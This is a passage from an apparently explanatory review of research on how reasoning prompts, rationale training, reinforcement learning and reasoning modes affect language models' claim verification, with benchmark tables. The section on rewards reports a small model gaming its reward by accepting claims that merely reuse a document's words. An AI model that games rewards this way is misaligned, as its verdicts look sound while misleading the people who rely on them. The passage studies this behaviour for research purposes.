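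The price of the extra accuracy is uncertain because the gain is uncertain. FOLK's lead has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so the true price could be anywhere from $1.40 to $3.10. For Llama's ten votes, the margin is wide enough that there may be no gain.

A net gain can also hide new errors. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting the wrong answers that an extra step corrects separately from the right answers it makes wrong. If a method corrects 100 verdicts and makes 90 others wrong, the net gain is 10, but a fact-checker has 90 new mistakes to find, perhaps on claims that looked settled.

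*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compares models judging other models' answers with and without a reasoning mode. On questions that needed reasoning, the reasoning mode alone was right in 16.6 per cent of cases, and the faster non-reasoning mode alone in 1.7 per cent. On ordinary chat, both were right 93.4 per cent of the time, so reasoning could add at most 6.6 points.

That favours using extra reasoning only on hard claims, as Chungkham and colleagues did with their verifier. A classifier used the model's internal activity to identify claims that looked simple, and the model answered those only once. This made the system 1.8 times as fast as drawing ten answers for every claim, with no loss in macro-F1. But when two people rated the complexity of 100 claims, the classifier's precision against their ratings was only 71 per cent, and any hard claim it mistakes for a simple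 one gets a single unchecked answer.

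## Whether training a model to reason does what the prompts did not

There are two possible explanations for the small, unstable gains from prompts in claim verification. Sceptics say that checking a claim takes little reasoning, so better reasoning can't help much. The other explanation is that the models had never learned to reason about evidence, and a prompt can only draw on skills a model already has. If so, a model trained to write good verification steps should beat the same model with a prompt, and by more than a model trained only on verdicts would.

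### A small model that writes a rationale first

Rao and colleagues ran this test on Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion parameters. They call the trained version ThinknCheck, and built it in four steps:

1. They took 30,400 pairs of a document and a claim from LLMAggreFact, a collection of nine test sets.
2. GPT-4o-mini wrote short reasoning and a yes/no verdict for each pair.
3. They discarded the pairs where that verdict disagreed with the correct label, about a fifth of the total.
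4. They trained Gemma on most of the rest, so that it learned to write the reasoning and then the verdict.

Their measure is balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on supported claims and accuracy on unsupported ones. If 790 of 1,000 claims are supported, a model that always answers "supported" has an accuracy of 79 per cent but a balanced accuracy of 50 per cent, the same as guessing. The LLMAggreFact test has 29,300 pairs.

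| Model | Parameters | Writes reasoning | LLMAggreFact | SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, direct prompt | 1 billion | No | 55.7 | – |
| Gemma 3, told to think step by step | 1 billion | Yes | 51.4 | – |
| Gemma 3, trained on verdicts alone | 1 billion | No | 57.5 | 21.7 |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | Yes | 78.1 | 64.7 |
| AlignScore | 355 million | No | 70.4 | – |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | No | 77.4 | 50.0 |

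Before training, Gemma scored 4.3 points lower when it wrote out its reasoning. After training, the version that reasons scored 20.6 points higher than the version that doesn't. This fits the view that Gemma lacked the skill before training.

However, the 20.6-point gap doesn't prove that a small model needs written reasoning to check claims. AlignScore, which is about a third of Gemma's size, scores 70.4 without writing any reasoning, and MiniCheck comes within a point of ThinknCheck without it. Training on verdicts alone can evidently work, so the score of 57.5 probably reflects a training run that went badly. The mix of labels may be one cause. The weights that Rao and colleagues used elsewhere to balance the two labels imply that about 79 per cent of the training claims were supported, so a model could get most of them right by always answering "yes". ThinknCheck also had much more to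 learn from, because each of its examples included several sentences of reasoning from a stronger model.

The SciFact score of 21.7 is stranger, because random guessing would score about 50. A score this low suggests a fault, such as swapped labels or verdicts that the scoring software couldn't read.

ThinknCheck did not learn to reason in general. Rao and colleagues turned school maths problems into 2,634 claims, half of them true, and the model judged 52.2 per cent correctly. Adding 398 such claims and 614 scientific ones to its training data raised that to 61.0 per cent. Its rationales worked best at medium length, and Bu and colleagues found the same for longer chains. When its rationales were very short, ThinknCheck accepted too many claims, often because they repeated words from the document. When they were very long, it rejected too many.

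### Why rewards did worse than examples

Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs instead of giving it examples to imitate. The model wrote five answers to each claim. It earned points for including a reasoning section and a verdict in the right order, and more points for a correct verdict, with extra weight on the rarer label "not supported". When training started from the untrained model, balanced accuracy was 52.6, lower than with the direct prompt. When it started from a model already trained on the written rationales, balanced accuracy was 74.2, which is 3.9 points below ThinknCheck.

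The reward didn't depend on what the reasoning said, so a rationale based only on shared words earned as much as a careful one if both reached the correct verdict. Rao and colleagues read the outputs and found that the model had drifted towards this shortcut, often answering "yes" when a claim reused the document's phrasing.

The training ran for only 400 steps, and the model was tiny. Rewards have worked better elsewhere. In Yu and colleagues' work on combining known facts, rewarding models for correct answers was more effective than training them to imitate written reasoning.

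### Training a model on its own chains

A common way to improve a model at mathematics is to have it write many solutions and train it on those that reach the right answer. This works less well for verifying claims, because faulty reasoning often reaches the right verdict and so ends up in the training data.

Gong and colleagues designed STRIVE to filter out more of it, using the structured chains described earlier, which split a claim, identify each vague description and cite evidence. They wrote ten such chains by hand and trained Llama 3 8B on them. That model then wrote chains for 600 training claims, and a rule determined each verdict by refuting the claim if any part failed. When the verdict was wrong, the model tried again with a hint that revealed the correct one. A program kept only the chains that reached the correct verdict and followed the format, and the researchers trained the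 original Llama on those and the ten handwritten ones.

The scores are macro-F1 with gold evidence, on the same 6,962 claims as their prompting tests:

| Method | HoVer, two hops | HoVer, three hops | HoVer, four hops | FEVEROUS, sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, instruction only | 63.8 | 57.1 | 57.5 | 84.9 |
| Chain-of-thought, structured examples | 69.7 | 66.7 | 59.6 | 85.7 |
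| Trained on verdicts alone | 64.2 | 60.4 | 60.3 | 91.5 |
| Trained on its own free-form chains | 60.9 | 58.6 | 56.9 | 87.5 |
| STRIVE | 76.1 | 70.5 | 68.5 | 91.9 |

Gong and colleagues report that STRIVE improved on the direct prompt by an average of 31.4 per cent on HoVer, and on chain-of-thought by 20.7 per cent. In absolute terms, these gains are about 17 and 12 percentage points. Much of the 17-point gain doesn't require training, because structured examples in the prompt already gained 11 points. STRIVE scores 4 to 9 points higher than that prompt, more than chance would explain on each of the four sets.

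The comparison with training on verdicts alone is more convincing here than in the ThinknCheck paper, because verdict-only training on the same 600 claims raised every score well above the direct prompt's. STRIVE still beat it by 8 to 12 points on HoVer, so the model seems to have learned something about multi-hop claims from the written steps that it didn't learn from the labels. On FEVEROUS, where the claims are easier, the two methods were level.

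Self-training added little. It improved on the model trained only on the ten handwritten chains by roughly 1 point (1.6 per cent) at two hops and 3 points (4.4 per cent) at four, and both gains could be due to chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on ten good examples instead of showing them in the prompt. The evidence that free-form self-training does harm is also weak, since it scored 2.9 points below plain chain-of-thought at two hops and 0.6 below at four, both within the margin of error.

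STRIVE's chains can still omit part of a claim. One false claim was that orange is the main flavour of two "zero-calorie" soft drinks. The model split it into a part for each drink, left out "zero-calorie", and labelled the claim "supported".

### Training a model to split claims

A model trained to split text into claims might avoid that kind of error. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B only for this task and used a version of MiniCheck to check the claims. The model first decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable. It then rewrites the sentence to make sense on its own, notes relations such as cause or order, and finally lists the separate claims.

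The model first learned from 13,700 examples written by a Llama model fifty times its size, then trained with reinforcement learning on 2,300 labelled texts. The reward depended on the format, on how close MiniCheck came to the right verdict when it used the model's split, and on another language model's judgement of each piece against a checklist, with criteria such as whether the piece was checkable and kept its qualifiers.

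The trained model's macro-F1 averaged 71.8 over six test settings, against 69.2 for the same model with the same prompt but no training. Two other splitting prompts scored 69.8 and 65.5. An untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 71.3, so training roughly made up for the smaller model's size. The gains came from biographies written by chatbots, the kind of text in the reinforcement-learning data. On the two datasets of other chatbot answers, the trained model scored about a point lower than the untrained one.

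The checklist seems to have mattered for new kinds of text. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded only the format and MiniCheck's verdicts, and left out the earlier examples, the model learned to split less. Its score on biographies rose from 67.5 to as much as 72.7, but its score on a dataset of general-knowledge answers fell from 68.6 to 64.9 or lower. They did not test multi-hop claims, where splitting can help most, so a gain of 2.6 points may understate what this training could do there.

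### Solving a problem and checking it

A model can be good at reaching answers and still poor at noticing problems in what it has read. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, tested this with 91 US tax cases. They made 78 further versions by removing a necessary figure, and 108 by adding a sentence that contradicted a stated fact. Models had to return the tax owed, or nothing if the facts didn't determine it.

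In one case, Alice earned $39,212 in 2017, and she and her husband Bob filed separately. The tax is $6,621. Sadowski and Chudziak added a statement that the couple filed jointly, and GPT-5 mini returned $6,621 again. When they asked it in a separate call whether the facts were complete and consistent, its output identified the contradiction between filing separately and filing jointly.

Four of the six models, all of which reason by default, did well on the clean cases. These are the averages over three runs:

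| Model | Clean cases solved | Contradictory cases: declined to answer | Contradictory cases: gave the original answer | Contradictions flagged in a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 96.7% | 1.2% | 74.7% | 77.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 93.4% | 14.8% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 4.6% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.4% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 83.0% |

The models did not simply ignore defects, since they almost never gave the original answer when a figure was missing. A contradiction, however, leaves a model with a value for every step, so it can pick one of the conflicting values and continue.

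In Sadowski and Chudziak's tests, asking a model to check for contradictions also caught more of them than comparing its repeated answers would have. Disagreement between a model's three solutions would have flagged only 11 to 35 per cent of the contradictions, though most of the models ran at temperature zero, which keeps repeated answers similar. Refusing to answer whenever the check reported a contradiction lowered accuracy on clean cases by at most about 5 points.

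The other two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered without reasoning first. They solved only 29.7 and 17.9 per cent of the clean cases, but flagged 68.5 and 77.2 per cent of the contradictions. The models that reason by default were much better at solving but only slightly better at checking. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the models may differ in other ways, but we would expect this pattern if the two tasks draw on different skills.

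The answer format complicates this. A model that could return only a number or nothing may have detected the conflict and chosen which sentence to rely on, but it had no way to report this. The checking call also wrongly reported missing facts in 80 per cent of the clean cases, although its reports of contradictions were rarely false alarms.

The same split appears with single facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, and the models could recognise a fact as true before they could supply it. When training replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A closed-book checker could therefore approve an out-of-date claim even though it would correctly answer a question about the same fact.

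### Reasoning modes switched on and off

Developers' own reasoning modes allow a cleaner test than comparing different models, because a researcher can give the same model the same claims with the mode on and off. The best recent example comes from law. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave models a passage of legal text and the page it cites, and asked whether the page supports the point. The hardest false citations name the right case but the wrong page, so the text is on the right subject and usually doesn't support the point. The tests used about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from legal briefs. These are the results for GPT-5.4 with reasoning effort set to "none" and to "high":

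| | None | High |
|---|---|---|
| Court opinions: wrong-page citations caught | 48.5% | 59.8% |
| Court opinions: valid citations wrongly flagged | 15.6% | 13.1% |
| Briefs: wrong-page citations caught | 64.0% | 82.0% |
| Briefs: valid citations wrongly flagged | 14.6% | 14.4% |

With reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught more errors without raising more false alarms, so it became better at telling good citations from bad ones. Its average accuracy across the two kinds of citation rose by about 7 points on court opinions and 9 on briefs. When a prompt told models to verify support on the cited page, they also caught more errors but raised more false alarms. Reasoning made no difference when the citation named an unrelated case, since GPT-5.4 already caught at least 97 per cent of those.

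The baseline prompt asked for a rationale as well as a verdict, so the gain over a verdict alone might be larger. Some of the remaining misses may not be errors, since three legal analysts who checked a sample agreed with the labels 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

Reasoning seems to help less when the task is mainly reading. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports tests on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission exam. Thinking mode raised Claude Opus 4's score by 3.9 points on logical reasoning and 0.2 on reading comprehension. The model may have had little room to improve in reading, since it answered 96.3 per cent of reading questions correctly without thinking on a separate, shorter test.

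Reasoning also doesn't help a model that doesn't check for problems. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B weighed sources, some of which contained impossible statistics. The models treated those sources almost exactly like ones with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or off, over about 1,900 trials per condition.

Training a model to reason brings small gains in closed-book checking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* compared reasoning models from early 2025 with their ordinary counterparts on 6,137 PolitiFact claims. The reasoning models that did better gained 6 points of macro-F1 on average, while one reasoning model did 3 points worse than its counterpart. In tests of Qwen3 described in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), thinking helped the models find more false statements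 and made them answer "uncertain" less often. Some of that gain may come from giving more verdicts, as it did in the multilingual tests by Singhal and colleagues.

Davidson and colleagues tested newer models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They showed each model 4,370 facts twice, once with the correct numbers and once with altered ones. They also raised the reasoning effort from "low" to "medium", though the models still reason at both settings.

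| Model | Effort | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Low | 82% | 64% | 73% |
| | Medium | 90% | 61% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Low | 71% | 54% | 63% |
| | Medium | 91% | 43% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 82% | 83% | 83% |
| | Medium | 86% | 84% | 84% |

The averages rose by only 1 to 4 points. More reasoning mainly made the two GPT models more likely to answer "true", and the share of false statements that GPT-5.4 mini accepted rose from 46 to 57 per cent. A fact-checker who looked only at the average would miss that increase.
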